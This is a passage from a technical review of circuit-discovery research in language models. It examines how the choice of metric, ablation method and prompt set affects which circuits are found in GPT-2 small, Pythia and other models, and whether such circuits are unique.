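Chen and colleagues instead think that KL makes the search keep edges that preserve the overall output but do nothing for the task, such as edges that affect how probable "the" or "them" is. If every run keeps these edges, the circuits overlap more even when the part that determines the name varies as much as before.

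The edge counts fit the second reading better. On IOI, the average number of edges outside the common set fell only slightly, from about 285 with the task loss to about 270 with KL. On Docstring, it rose from about 1,420 to 1,860. KL mainly added many edges to the common set, and accuracy fell despite the extra edges. *IBCircuit* (2026) also found that IOI circuits with more nodes had a lower KL, and it regards small changes in an already large logit difference as unimportant.

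Still, the counts don't show which edges vary. Some edges that varied under the task loss may have become fixed under KL, while others began to vary. Researchers could test this by pruning each KL circuit further with the task loss. If the resulting circuits differed from each other as much as the original task-loss circuits do, the alternatives would still exist but be harder to see when circuits are selected with KL.

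Which edges count as superfluous depends on the behaviour being explained. The edges that set the probability of "them" aren't needed to explain how GPT-2 small chooses between two names, but they are needed to explain everything the model predicts on these prompts. Many of the task-loss circuits were not sufficient for that broader explanation.

### What each ablation leaves in place

Resample and mean ablation preserve the information that the prompts share, so on IOI the circuit only has to determine which name comes next. Under zero ablation, the circuit has to rebuild everything the answer depends on, including signals that are constant across prompts. Yavuz's capital-city neurons, for example, supply a constant signal and mattered only under zero ablation.

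Li and Subramani describe another option, optimal ablation, which replaces a component's output with the constant that minimises the model's loss.

Miller and colleagues show that the choice of ablation changes the circuit in a network whose algorithm is known. They study a tiny transformer whose weights were compiled by Tracr from a short program that computes, at each position, what share of the tokens so far are "x". The model uses the edge from the input to its one active attention head only for the tokens' positions. Positions are the same in every prompt, so resample ablation of this edge changes nothing and the circuit can leave it out, but zero ablation removes the positions, so the circuit must include the edge.

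Conmy and colleagues counted this edge as part of the correct circuit, but the three search methods they tested used or approximated resample ablation, so the methods seemed to make mistakes. When Miller and colleagues defined the correct circuit by resample ablation and made all three methods work on edges, each method recovered it perfectly. A network can therefore have one correct circuit under each ablation, and these circuits can differ.

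Resample ablation can also introduce evidence for a wrong answer. In one task, Pythia-2.8B picks a famous athlete's sport from three options. Under mean ablation of the whole model, its accuracy is about one third, the same as guessing. Under resample ablation, its accuracy is 0%, because the corrupted prompt always names an athlete from a different sport and the model gives that sport instead.

Miller and colleagues report that a published circuit for this task also scored 0% under resample ablation. They don't fault the original researchers, who were looking for where the model recalls the fact, not for a complete circuit. But the example shows that a circuit may have to overcome a specific wrong answer under resample ablation, whereas under mean ablation it only has to improve on a guess.

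Circuits tolerate having activations replaced with a fixed average more easily than with values that change from run to run. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* reports that circuits met the mean ablation condition much more easily than a stricter one taken from causal scrubbing. Causal scrubbing tests an explanation by replacing activations with others that should make no difference if the explanation is correct.

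Circuits found under one ablation often fail under another. For example, the ACDC circuit for IOI failed when Yu and colleagues tested it with zero ablation. Bayat Makou and colleagues used resample ablation to find their ACDC circuits, and under that same ablation the circuits were right on 88% to 96% of prompts in the four larger Pythia models. Under mean ablation, accuracy across all five models was between 14% and 68%. Under zero ablation, it was near chance in the larger models.

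### ACDC with zeros

Chen and colleagues repeated their head-order test of ACDC under zero ablation, with the same threshold τ:

| Ablation | Average edges | Edges in every circuit | Edges in any circuit | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resample | 353 | 174 | 608 | 90.75% |
| Zero | 2,195 | 302 | 6,951 | 87.50% |

The edges common to all circuits make up 49% of an average circuit under resample ablation but only 14% under zero ablation. The zero-ablation circuits are also six times as large, so their apparent lower uniqueness could be due to size as well as to the ablation method. Raising τ until both kinds of circuit had the same number of edges, or the same accuracy, would separate the two effects.

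Constant signals could explain both the size of the circuit and the variety of sufficient sets. If hundreds of edges each carry a small part of the same constant, the circuit needs many of them, but it may not matter which. There would then be a huge number of sufficient sets, as there are with heads that contribute equally. This could happen even if the model identified the right name in the same way in every set. Running the search with the average values restored on every ablated edge would test this.

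Conmy and colleagues found that replacing activations with zeros generally led to circuits with a lower loss than replacing them with corrupted activations. They suggest that zeros disrupt the negative components more. But zeros also led to a lower loss in control networks with permuted weights, where trained components such as the negative name movers shouldn't survive intact. At least part of the improvement may therefore be unrelated to what the model learned.

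A better experiment can reduce the influence of the ablation method. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) ranked the heads of GPT-2 small to try to identify the backup heads for IOI, and scored each ranking on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Ranking heads by the effect of ablating each one alone scored 0.60 with zero ablation, 0.69 with resampling and 0.75 with mean ablation. The paper's own method, which ablates heads in combination, scored between 0.94 and 0.97 with these three and with random noise. Backup heads do little until other heads are removed, so ablating heads one at a time was a poor way to find them under any ablation method.

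### How far the scores moved in 2024

Miller and colleagues made the first broad comparison of these choices. They describe an ablation experiment by six properties: how finely it divides the network, whether it ablates nodes or edges, what value it substitutes, which token positions it affects, whether it destroys or restores the signal, and whether it acts on the circuit or its complement. Of the seven earlier studies they compared, no two matched on all six.

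They then retested the IOI circuit of Wang and colleagues, which had originally recovered 87% of the full model's logit difference:

| Change to the test | Effect on the recovered logit difference |
|---|---|
| Ablate edges instead of nodes | Much higher, with a median well over 100% at the circuit's own token positions |
| Use resample instead of mean ablation | Lower, clearly so for nodes but not for edges |
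| Ablate at every token position | Lower |
| Compute the mean from more prompts | Higher |
| Average the percentages of single prompts | Much higher |

The score also depends on whether we average before or after calculating percentages, even when the outputs stay the same. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 3 and 2. Both average 2.5, so the circuit recovers 100% if we average the differences first. If we calculate the percentages first, they are 75% and 200%, which average 137.5%.

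Scores also varied widely between prompts, which the averages hid. The middle half of the scores spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few scores reached tens of thousands of percent. This can happen when the full model gives the two names nearly equal logits. For example, if the model's logit difference is 0.01 and the circuit's is 2, the circuit recovers 20,000%. A circuit can therefore match the model on average even if its logit difference is too large on some prompts and too small on others.

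These shifts can change which circuit is selected, because a search stops when a score crosses a threshold. The IOI circuit scores 87%, just above the 85% that Hanna and colleagues asked for. Wang and colleagues would probably have added heads if their test had given lower scores, and could have removed some if it had given scores over 100%. Miller and colleagues likewise argue that other methods might have led to a different circuit and a different account of the algorithm.

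They recommend testing a circuit at the level of detail its authors use to describe it, by ablating edges if the circuit is a set of edges and using position-specific ablations if it specifies positions. For most other choices, they see no single correct method and ask researchers to state exactly what they did.

### A common scale without a common ablation

Later work partly agrees on how to report scores. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) averages the metric over prompts, then normalises faithfulness much as Hanna and colleagues do, with 0 for the empty circuit (everything ablated) and 1 for the full model. The paper also runs the model with the circuit itself ablated, which should give a score close to 0.

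The empty circuit's output depends on the ablation method. Under resample ablation, it is the output for the corrupted prompt, while under mean ablation it is a typical output for the reference prompts. A score of 0.9 therefore measures progress from a different starting point under each method. The field has not settled on one method. That paper uses mean ablation, Bayat Makou and colleagues mainly use resample ablation, and Chen and colleagues mainly use zero ablation.

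Chen and colleagues describe MIB, a 2025 interpretability benchmark, as rewarding circuits that perform well with as few components as possible. A shared test makes search methods easier to compare, but it gives no basis for choosing between two different circuits with the same size and score.

Researchers can also report how their results depend on the ablation. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) measures the effect of fixed sets of heads by removing them and by patching in two directions, without assuming that all three methods will identify the same circuit.

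### Selected edges or all edges of selected components

Researchers who describe a circuit as a set of edges often test a larger set. Bayat Makou and colleagues distinguish edge-level evaluation, which keeps only the selected edges, from source-level evaluation, which keeps all the outgoing edges of every component with at least one selected outgoing edge.

The difference can be large. In GPT-2 small, an attention head in the first layer has 409 outgoing edges: 396 to later heads, 12 to MLP blocks and one to the output. If a search selects one of these edges, source-level evaluation keeps all 409.

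Bayat Makou and colleagues measured the gap on the edges shared by circuits from all five sets of prompts in their Pythia study. In the smallest model, source-level accuracy was 22 percentage points higher than edge-level accuracy. In the largest, the gap was 85 points, with about 12% accuracy at the edge level and about 97% at the source level. The shared edges are only part of each circuit, and the gap for complete circuits would have to be much smaller because their edge-level accuracy was already high. But the result shows that a set of edges that fails by itself can look almost perfect when the test adds edges that the search left out.

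The looser test doesn't always give the higher score. On the IOI circuit, Miller and colleagues got a higher score by ablating edges than by ablating nodes, even though ablating edges leaves fewer connections in place. Some of the extra connections left by node ablation probably work against the right name, for instance through the negative heads. The logit difference has no upper limit, so removing those connections would raise the score above 100%.

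Source-level evaluation also hides alternative circuits. Suppose a head can pass the answer to the output through either of two later components, and either route is sufficient. There are then two minimal circuits at the edge level, one for each route. Source-level evaluation keeps both of the head's edges when either is selected, so the two circuits pass the same information out of the head and are no longer distinct alternatives.

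A source-level test is adequate for claims about which components send out useful information, but not for claims about how they are connected. The two Docstring sheaves of Chen and colleagues connect nearly the same nodes in different ways, so a source-level test would run almost the same network for both.

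## How the choice of prompts selects the circuit

To define a task, researchers have to choose prompts as well as a metric and an ablation. In practice, a task such as IOI is a set of prompts made from a few templates. A minimal circuit for the whole set need not be minimal for any part of it.

Suppose a network receives two kinds of prompt, P and Q, and certain heads can each handle one kind alone:

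| Heads that can do P | Heads that can do Q | Minimal circuits for P and Q together |
|---|---|---|
| a or b | c or d | {a, c}, {a, d}, {b, c}, {b, d} |
| a or b | b or c | {b}, {a, c} |
| a or b | b | {b} |

In the first row, every minimal circuit for the mixture contains one head that P doesn't need and one that Q doesn't need. Mixing the prompts also raises the number of minimal circuits from two for each kind to four. In the last row, mixing leaves only one minimal circuit, because only b works for both kinds of prompt. A broader set of prompts can therefore increase or reduce the number of minimal circuits.

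These circuits have to work on both kinds of prompt, but a threshold on average accuracy may not require this. If Q makes up a tenth of the prompts and the threshold is 90%, a circuit that fails on every Q prompt can still pass.

### Two orders of the names

The right answer to an IOI prompt can be the first or second name mentioned. In the standard example, the prompt begins "When Mary and John" and the answer is Mary. Researchers call this order ABBA, where A is the right answer and B is the repeated name. If the prompt begins "When John and Mary" instead, they call the order BABA. Chen and colleagues use equal numbers of each.

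When Chen and colleagues banned the edges of the three-edge circuit, their search found no circuit above 80% on the mixture, but on either order alone it found circuits that did the task well with less than 3.5% of the model's edges. The complements of these circuits were right 48% to 49% of the time, which is about chance. They conclude that the three edges look indispensable only when IOI is treated as a single task.

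However, each half is an easier task than the whole. A circuit can score 100% on ABBA prompts alone by always choosing the first name, and on BABA prompts alone by always choosing the second, without detecting which name occurs twice. Either rule is right on only half of the mixture. The new circuits may therefore have worked without the three edges because neither half requires the full IOI computation.

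The failed search on the mixture suggests that a circuit accurate on ABBA prompts does little better than chance on BABA prompts, and vice versa. A circuit that was right on all ABBA prompts and more than 60% of BABA prompts would be right on more than 80% of the mixture. The search found no such circuit, though it may have missed one. If none exists, the ABBA and BABA circuits are circuits for different tasks rather than alternative circuits for IOI.

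### Changing the names or the comparison prompts

Smaller changes to the prompts can also change the circuit. EAP makes no random choices, so the same prompts always give the same circuit. When Chen and colleagues changed only the names in the IOI prompts, EAP selected different edges, and the circuits overlapped less as the researchers kept more edges. They argue that names are irrelevant to the task, so a method that had found a unique mechanism should return the same circuit for "Alice and Bob" as for "John and Mary".

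The rule doesn't depend on the names, but EAP's gradients do, because each name has its own vector. The falling overlap would make sense if the strongest edges were much the same for all names and the weaker ones had nearly equal scores. The EAP circuits also did relatively poorly on IOI, so this result is better evidence of an unstable ranking than of several sufficient circuits.

The choice of contrast prompts also affects which circuit is found. *CircuitSteer* (2026) looks for connected features in Gemma-2-2B that are more active on target prompts than on contrast prompts, then uses them to steer the model's behaviour. One test changed only the contrast prompts. On a toxicity task, replacing them with unrelated web text lowered the edge overlap with the original circuit to 0.07, but the steering vectors and their effect remained similar. On a sycophancy task with multiple-choice questions,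 using contrast prompts in another format made the search fail completely, because it could no longer separate sycophancy from the format.

In the toxicity result, very different edges led to similar behaviour, so a difference in edges alone doesn't show that the model handles two sets of prompts differently.

### Copying common and rare words

Bayat Makou and colleagues studied this problem in the most detail, using a task whose rule stays the same while the words change. Each prompt has five random words, a target word, ten distracting words and then the first five words again. The model should continue with the target word.

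They sorted words by their frequency in The Pile, the text used to train the Pythia models, and in four conditions drew the words of each prompt from a single frequency band. Within a band, the most common word is about 3.5 times as frequent as the rarest. They also matched word lengths across bands. A fifth condition drew words from all four bands in proportion to their frequency. They ran ACDC on three fresh sets of prompts for each combination of five models and five conditions, which gave 75 circuits.

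In the table, the strict core is the set of edges that ACDC selected in all five conditions:

| Model | Overlap, same band | Overlap, different bands | Accuracy on own band | Accuracy on other bands | Circuit accuracy kept by strict core |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.795 | 0.763 | 42% | 39% | 71% |
| Pythia-160M | 0.589 | 0.557 | 92% | 90% | 67% |
| Pythia-410M | 0.446 | 0.430 | 96% | 95% | 53% |
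| Pythia-1B | 0.478 | 0.465 | 93% | 90% | 45% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.385 | 0.366 | 88% | 86% | 14% |

The smallest model does the task badly even when intact, with an accuracy between 30% and 67%, so its results are harder to interpret.

Word frequency slightly affects which edges ACDC selects. Two circuits from the same frequency band share 8 to 55 more edges than two from different bands, in circuits of 400 to 3,600 edges. Most of the difference between circuits appears even when the band stays the same. In the largest model, only 21% to 27% of the edges recurred in all three runs on one band, yet circuits from different runs did equally well on each other's prompts.

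The edges that seem specific to one band are the least stable. Between 87% and 93% of them appeared in only one of the three runs, and about 1% appeared in all three, compared with 57% to 82% of the edges in the strict core. A researcher who ran ACDC once per band would find hundreds of apparently specialised edges, but nearly all of them would be different in another run.

### The core that most bands share

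The strict core became less sufficient as the models grew, but a looser core did much better. Bayat Makou and colleagues built this looser core from every edge that appeared in at least three of the five conditions. In the four models above 70 million parameters, this majority core recovered at least 99% of the full circuits' performance.

The majority core contains many of the heads expected to take part in copying. Previous-token heads record which word came before each position, and induction heads use this record to find what followed an earlier occurrence of the current word. In the largest model, even the strict core contains all 25 heads with the induction attention pattern.

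The majority core recovers nearly all the performance, but this doesn't make it a unique minimal circuit, because it can include edges that some of the five circuits lack. The strict core contains only the edges that all five share. In the largest model, it is right only about 12% of the time, while the five circuits are mostly right on every band. If the network is monotone, it must therefore have at least two minimal circuits, as must any monotone network with sufficient circuits whose shared edges are not sufficient on their own.

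The Pythia circuits therefore probably reflect real non-uniqueness. The network can do the same copying with different sets of edges, and which set ACDC finds depends partly on small differences between prompts. Bayat Makou and colleagues leave open whether the intact model also uses several independent pathways, because testing this would require targeted ablation of more than one circuit.

### Evidence that the bands share a mechanism

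Good transfer between bands is the main reason to think the bands share a mechanism. Bayat Makou and colleagues also measured how much adding a band's remaining edges to the strict core improves accuracy. In the largest model, these edges raised accuracy by 75.6 percentage points on their own band and by 73.3 points on the others. The same number of random edges added 1 point. Across the five models, the gain on other bands was between 81% and 97% of the gain on the edges' own band.

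The test seems to have restored all of a circuit's edges outside the strict core, although the paper describes the added edges as those found in only one condition. The gains match the whole gap between the strict core and the full circuit in every model, and the paper also reports that edges found in only one condition contribute almost nothing. If the test did restore all the edges, it largely repeats the finding that whole circuits transfer well and does not separately test the edges specific to one band.

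A small advantage of 1.6 to 2.9 points remained on the circuit's own band. It vanished under zero ablation, which Bayat Makou and colleagues take as a sign that resample ablation caused it. But zero ablation left the three largest models near chance, so there was little accuracy to compare. Under mean ablation, the advantage in those models was larger, at 5 to 7 points, but not statistically significant. Slight specialisation is still possible.

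Transfer accuracy also depended on direction, which the averages don't show. In the largest model, circuits from the two rarer bands were right on 92.1% of prompts with more common words, while circuits from the two more common bands were right on only 71.7% of prompts with rarer words. Size may explain this, because the rare-word circuits were larger and contained most of the edges in the common-word circuits. On a second task, subject-verb agreement, the rare-word circuits were not consistently larger, and the difference reversed in four of the five models. Circuits for that task also transferred well between bands, and their majority cores recovered nearly all the accuracy.

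Bayat Makou and colleagues then swapped activations at the last position between prompts from different bands. In the four larger models, the output followed the swapped activations at least 94% of the time, as often as when both prompts came from the same band. This is limited evidence of a shared mechanism, because the swaps worked best in late layers, such as layer 23 of 24, where the model has probably already found the answer. Success there shows that the bands represent the answer in the same way, but the model could still have computed it differently in each band.

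### A control with two planted rules

Finding no difference in mechanism is informative only if the test could have detected one. Bayat Makou and colleagues therefore trained ten small transformers on a task with two rules, where the first token of the prompt determines which rule applies. Under one rule, the model finds a token's earlier occurrence in the prompt and copies the token that followed it. Under the other, it outputs the token's partner from a table memorised in training, regardless of the rest of the prompt.

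Seven models learned both rules. In six of them, ablating the attention heads after the first layer damaged copying but not recall of the memorised table, and ablating the MLP blocks in the same layers did the reverse. This test didn't involve circuit discovery, and it indicates that the six models had a separate mechanism for each rule.

The researchers then ran the same search and comparisons as for the frequency bands. Circuits for the same rule overlapped by 0.789 on average and transferred almost perfectly. Circuits for different rules overlapped by 0.211, compared with 0.141 expected from their sizes alone. They answered 57.7% of the other rule's prompts correctly, while guessing between the two rules' answers would give 50%. The edges specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other.

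The control shows that the method can detect two mechanisms when one relies on attention and the other on MLP blocks, but not whether it would detect a smaller difference, such as between two mechanisms in a pretrained model that share most of their components. The search also keeps or removes an edge at all token positions at once. If the model used the same edge at different positions for two kinds of prompt, a transferred circuit would include it for both, and the method would miss the difference.

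### Several mechanisms within one task

Other researchers have found sets of prompts whose circuits don't transfer. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, first showed that a single circuit can hide two mechanisms. They mixed addition problems with entity binding, in which the model reads a list such as "The key is in box D, the rose is in box C" and says what a given box contains. The circuits consisted of the top 5% of edges in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and the scores are normalised faithfulness:

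| Prompts used to find the circuit | Score on addition | Score on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Equal mixture | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The mixed circuit performed both tasks at least as well as the specialised circuits. Of its edges, 28% were in both specialised circuits, 15% only in the addition circuit, 55% only in the entity-binding circuit and 2% in neither. High faithfulness on a set of prompts therefore does not indicate that the model processes them all in the same way.

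The mixed circuit kept only 43% of the addition circuit's edges, yet did addition equally well. So more than half of the addition circuit's edges were either superfluous or replaceable by others.

Rai and colleagues then looked for the same problem within single tasks. They wrote 32 variants of four tasks, for example by changing the number of people in an IOI prompt or using letters instead of names. For each pair of related variants, they found a circuit on each and tested it on the other. A transfer failed if the transferred circuit did worse than the one found on that variant by more than sampling noise could explain.

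| Task | Both directions work | One direction works | Neither works |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Sequence completion | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| All pairs | 43 | 86 | 7 |

Only the seven pairs in the last column are strong evidence of separate mechanisms. Most pairs transferred in only one direction, which could mean that one variant needs everything the other needs plus something more. A shortfall can also be small even when it exceeds the noise. By this standard, the common and rare words in Pythia-1.4B might also count as a one-way pair.

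Some failures were large, though. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a circuit for questions about the first item in an entity-binding list scored 0.93 on those questions and 0.27 on questions about the eighth. The score dropped more when the positions were farther apart, so the model may not switch between two mechanisms at any one point in the list.

### Grouping prompts before the search

If the prompts in a set trigger several mechanisms, averaging edge scores over all of them will blend the circuits. To avoid this, Rai and colleagues propose recording which edges have the highest attribution scores on each prompt, grouping prompts with similar patterns, and running an ordinary circuit search on each group.

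The method worked well when the prompts came from different tasks. In GPT-2 small, it divided a mixture of IOI and sequence completion prompts into seven groups, none of which contained prompts from both tasks. IOI circuits scored close to zero on nearly all the sequence prompts, and vice versa.

Within a task, the results were less clear. For the seven pairs of variants that failed to transfer in either direction, the groups mostly matched the variants. Four of these pairs gave circuits that clearly worked on different variants, compared with two of the seven under random grouping. For the other 129 pairs, the method was not consistently better than random grouping. Rai and colleagues also set the number of groups in these tests, so the number of mechanisms was not a result of the method. They treat the groups as hypotheses, which fits the evidence.

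Wu and colleagues found a similar division in subject-verb agreement. When they scored edges in GPT-2 small separately for different sentence templates, the resulting circuits fell into two clearly separate groups. Since the number of possible templates is unlimited, they suggest that a comprehensive circuit for a task may be unattainable. But they compared edge scores and circuits, which the Pythia study shows can differ even when function does not. Testing each group's circuit on the other group's templates would show whether there are two mechanisms.

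The evidence of different computations is more direct for IOI. In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco and colleagues (2026) trace a circuit for each prompt from a single run, without ablation. Their method also extracts the signals that make a head attend to a particular token. The circuits formed well-defined families, and heads in different families received systematically different signals for identifying the right name. Bayat Makou and colleagues report that this held in GPT-2 small, Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B, and that the prompts differed in features such as the order of the names.

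Franco and colleagues studied IOI in four languages and found that the model used many of the same components for each language, but the signals between those components often differed. Two prompts can therefore share a circuit, described as a list of components, without sharing the details of the computation. This is the reverse of the Pythia result, in which the circuits had different edges but seemed to do the same thing.

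### One circuit per prompt

Another approach is to find a circuit for every prompt and see which components recur. Li and Subramani did this for six tasks in five models, using 1,000 prompts per task. Each prompt's circuit Cᵢ consists of the highest-scoring 10% of components. They then build a consensus circuit by a simple rule:

S_P = all components that belong to Cᵢ for at least a share P of the prompts

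With P at 50%, a component belongs to the consensus if it appears in at least half of the single-prompt circuits. This rule can exclude interchangeable components. If neuron a appears in a third of the circuits, b in another third and c in the remaining third, none of them belongs to the consensus, even though every prompt needs one of the three.

Li and Subramani measured how much of an average prompt's circuit the consensus covers (consistency). They also compared the damage from ablating a task's own consensus circuit with the damage from ablating those of the other five tasks (specificity). These results use EAP-IG scores:

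| Unit | Prompt's circuit covered by the consensus (median) | Extra accuracy lost when the circuit is the task's own |
|---|---|---|
| Attention heads and MLP blocks | 88.6% | 0.7 points |
| MLP neurons | 3.9% | 29.4 points |

At the level of heads and blocks, circuits are very similar across prompts, whether or not the prompts come from the same task. At the level of neurons, the consensus is specific to its task but leaves out nearly all of a single prompt's circuit. A second scoring method, relevance patching, showed the same contrast.

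The choice of units explains part of the consistency at the coarse level. In the two Gemma models, MLP blocks make up 93.5% and 98.5% of the consensus circuits. Gemma-2-2B has 234 components, so a circuit of 10% has about 23. The model has 26 MLP blocks, so if nearly all the components in a circuit are MLP blocks, the circuit includes most of them, and any two such circuits must overlap heavily whatever the prompts are.

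The scoring method affected the circuit more than the task did. Two EAP-IG circuits for different tasks overlapped by 0.56 on average, while the EAP-IG and relevance patching circuits for the same task overlapped by only 0.23. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components belonged to the EAP-IG circuits of all six tasks. Fourteen were MLP blocks and three were attention heads, one of which mostly attended to the marker at the start of the text. A core that recurs across prompts may therefore consist largely of components the model needs whatever the task.

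The low consistency of neurons across prompts has two possible explanations. Different prompts may need different neurons, or every prompt may be able to use any of several neurons whose scores happen to vary from prompt to prompt. Li and Subramani tested whether removing the consensus neurons hurts performance, but that test can't distinguish between these explanations. To distinguish them, we would have to keep one prompt's neurons, ablate the rest and see whether the model still answers another prompt.

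### Running each circuit on the other prompts

The same exchange works for any two circuits from different sets of prompts. If each circuit also works on the other's prompts, the simplest explanation is one mechanism with several descriptions. If both fail, the model probably has different mechanisms for the two sets. Overlap can't replace this test, as three of the comparisons above show:

| Prompts compared | Edge overlap | Score on own prompts | Score on the other prompts |
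|---|---|---|---|
| Words of different frequency, Pythia-1.4B | 0.37 | 88% | 86% |
| First and eighth item in a list, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.41 | 0.93 | 0.27 |
| Two planted rules, small transformers | 0.21 | 99.9% | 57.7% |

The list circuits share slightly more edges than the Pythia circuits but transfer far worse. (The scores in the middle row are normalised faithfulness from the first-item circuit, and the other scores are accuracies.) Among the 136 pairs that Rai and colleagues tested, median overlap was 0.54 for pairs that transferred both ways and 0.55 for pairs that transferred only one way.

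Transfer also determines whether two circuits are alternatives. Suppose C is a minimal circuit for prompts P, D is a different minimal circuit for prompts Q, and each is also sufficient on the other's prompts. Then C and D are two different minimal circuits for P and Q combined, because any smaller part of C fails on P and any smaller part of D fails on Q. If neither circuit transfers, they perform different tasks, so the difference between them is not evidence of non-uniqueness.

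This argument holds only if the circuits are minimal. A large circuit may transfer because it contains a second mechanism, as the mixture of addition and entity binding did, and the full network transfers to any set of prompts. Trimming both circuits before exchanging the prompts reduces this risk and may also show whether a one-way transfer is due only to a difference in size.

A circuit found on one set of prompts can fail on another even if the intact model uses the same mechanism for both. For example, a search on ABBA prompts might find a circuit that always picks the first name, which is correct on those prompts but wrong on BABA prompts. Even good transfer in both directions doesn't prove that the model computes the answer in the same way on both sets, because the same components can carry different signals, as Franco and colleagues found.

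## What "the circuit" can mean when there are several

When several circuits pass the same test on the same prompts, each of them is *a* circuit for the behaviour. Calling one of them *the* circuit adds a further claim, and researchers don't all mean the same thing by it. There are at least six possible meanings:

| Meaning of "the circuit" | Who takes this view | When it would hold |
|---|---|---|
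| The one mechanism the model uses | Most earlier circuit research, according to Chen and colleagues | There is only one minimal set, and its components do the same job in the intact model |
| One of many interchangeable sets | Chen and colleagues; Bayat Makou and colleagues | The sets do equally well on every test that matters for the purpose |
| The core that all or most circuits share | Bayat Makou and colleagues, for edges that most circuits share | The core is sufficient by itself |
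| The union of all minimal sets | Wang and colleagues, in effect, through their completeness criterion | The union is still much smaller than the network |
| One algorithm that several sets of edges describe | Bayat Makou and colleagues | The sets compute the same intermediate steps as well as the same answers |
| A tool for prediction and control | A position that Méloux and colleagues discuss | The circuit works for its intended use |

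### How the readings fare

Chen and colleagues call the idea of a single mechanism the Functional Anisotropy Hypothesis. They see it, for example, in Wang and colleagues' stated aim of finding the subgraph "responsible for completing the task".

The uniqueness hypothesis fails as a general rule, since GPT-2 small, for example, still does IOI without its three name movers. The best evidence for it comes from the five seed models of He and colleagues, in which exactly one pair of heads could switch the answer, but switching an answer is different from producing one. Uniqueness wouldn't be enough either, because the components also have to do the same job in an ordinary run, and the only attention head in the three-edge IOI circuit doesn't do so.

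The idea of interchangeable sets does better, at least on average. When Bayat Makou and colleagues tested circuits on prompts from another draw of the same frequency band, the circuits were 99% to 102% as accurate as on their own draw. But in the four larger Pythia models, two circuits were both right or both wrong on 78% to 93% of individual prompts. If two circuits made mistakes independently, they would agree on 79% of prompts at 88% accuracy and on 92% at 96% accuracy. The circuits' mistakes may therefore have little in common, so it can matter which circuit one has.

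When there are several minimal sufficient sets, the core of components common to all of them is only part of an explanation. If the core were itself sufficient, it would be the only minimal set, and there would be a single mechanism. A core of edges that *most* circuits share can be sufficient without being unique, but its contents depend on which circuits the search returned. The edges common to all the circuits found can also include some that aren't in the true core. For example, all 20 penalised IOI sheaves contain the three edges, though none of the three is indispensable.

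Taking the union of all minimal sets avoids choosing between them, but the union can be very large. In the five-head network at threshold 7, it is the whole network. The 20 penalised IOI sheaves together cover 23% of GPT-2 small's edges, although many of those edges are probably superfluous. A union shows where a behaviour could come from, but it may include components that the intact model never relies on for it.

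There is reasonable evidence that the many sets of edges found for copying in Pythia implement one algorithm. Besides testing transfer between circuits, Bayat Makou and colleagues examined the weights and found that heads with the induction pattern are more strongly connected to earlier previous-token heads than other heads in the same layers are, as the known copying algorithm requires. The researchers also read off each layer's provisional prediction. The probability of the right token rose in nearly the same way in the strict core and the full circuit, with a correlation of at least 0.99. This correlation is weaker evidence, because any two curves that start low and rise in the later layers will correlate strongly.

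The case for a single algorithm looks weaker on IOI, where the name movers copy the right name but the three-edge circuit probably suppresses the name that appears more often. The algorithm isn't necessarily unique either. Méloux and colleagues looked for two candidate algorithms in a small XOR network and found 159 ways to map one or the other onto it, all of which passed every activation-swapping test.

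### Almost nothing shared, or a core that does nearly all the work

The two main studies of 2026 seem to contradict each other. Chen and colleagues report that 20 circuits share almost nothing, while Bayat Makou and colleagues report a shared core that recovers at least 99% of the performance. They set up their main experiments very differently:

| | Chen and colleagues | Bayat Makou and colleagues |
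|---|---|---|
| Task and model | IOI in GPT-2 small | Copying in five Pythia models |
| The right answer has to beat | One other name | Every other token |
| The search favours | A high probability for the answer, and low overlap | A close match to all the model's predictions |
| Edges outside the circuit | Carry zeros | Carry values from a corrupted prompt |
| Inputs counted per head | Three | One |
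| Edges in the core | Those in all 20 circuits | Those in at least three of five conditions |

Much of the disagreement comes from comparing the share of edges that circuits have in common with the share of performance that those edges preserve. The 11 edges common to all 20 IOI circuits are 0.15% of the edges that appear in any of them, but they score above 90% by themselves. In the largest Pythia model, the edges common to all five conditions keep only 14% of the circuits' accuracy. If "core" means the edges every circuit shares, the IOI circuits have the stronger core, even though that study reports almost no overlap.

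The scores aren't on the same scale, though. Guessing gives 50% on IOI and almost 0% on copying, so a score of 90% on IOI is only 80% of the way from guessing to a perfect score.

The metric explains much of the difference in overlap. When Chen and colleagues ran Edge Pruning with KL divergence and corrupted-prompt values, as in the Pythia study, the least similar IOI circuits overlapped by 0.34, compared with average overlaps of 0.37 to 0.59 in the four larger Pythia models. When they used the task loss with the same ablation, the lowest IOI overlap was 0.064, so zero ablation can't be the only reason for low overlap.

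The measured overlap between circuits probably also depends on how each study counts edges. GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M have the same number of layers and heads, but the GPT-2 graph has 32,491 edges and the Pythia graph has 11,467, mainly because the Pythia graph doesn't separate a head's query, key and value inputs. If one circuit feeds a component's output into a head's query and another feeds it into the same head's value, those connections are one edge in the Pythia graph but two in the GPT-2 graph. Merging the three inputs in the IOI sheaves and recalculating their overlap would show the size of this effect.

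Superfluous edges explain much of the rest. At a threshold of 90%, the roughly 900 edges that each IOI sheaf adds to the shared 11 are unnecessary. In the Pythia study, Bayat Makou and colleagues ranked edges by a separate importance score. Between 59% and 84% of the edges found in only one condition ranked too low to be included in a circuit of that size, while edges in the strict core typically ranked well above the cutoff.

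Some non-uniqueness remains, because the circuits in the largest Pythia model mostly work but their strict core does not. Whether any remains for IOI above the 90% threshold is an open question.

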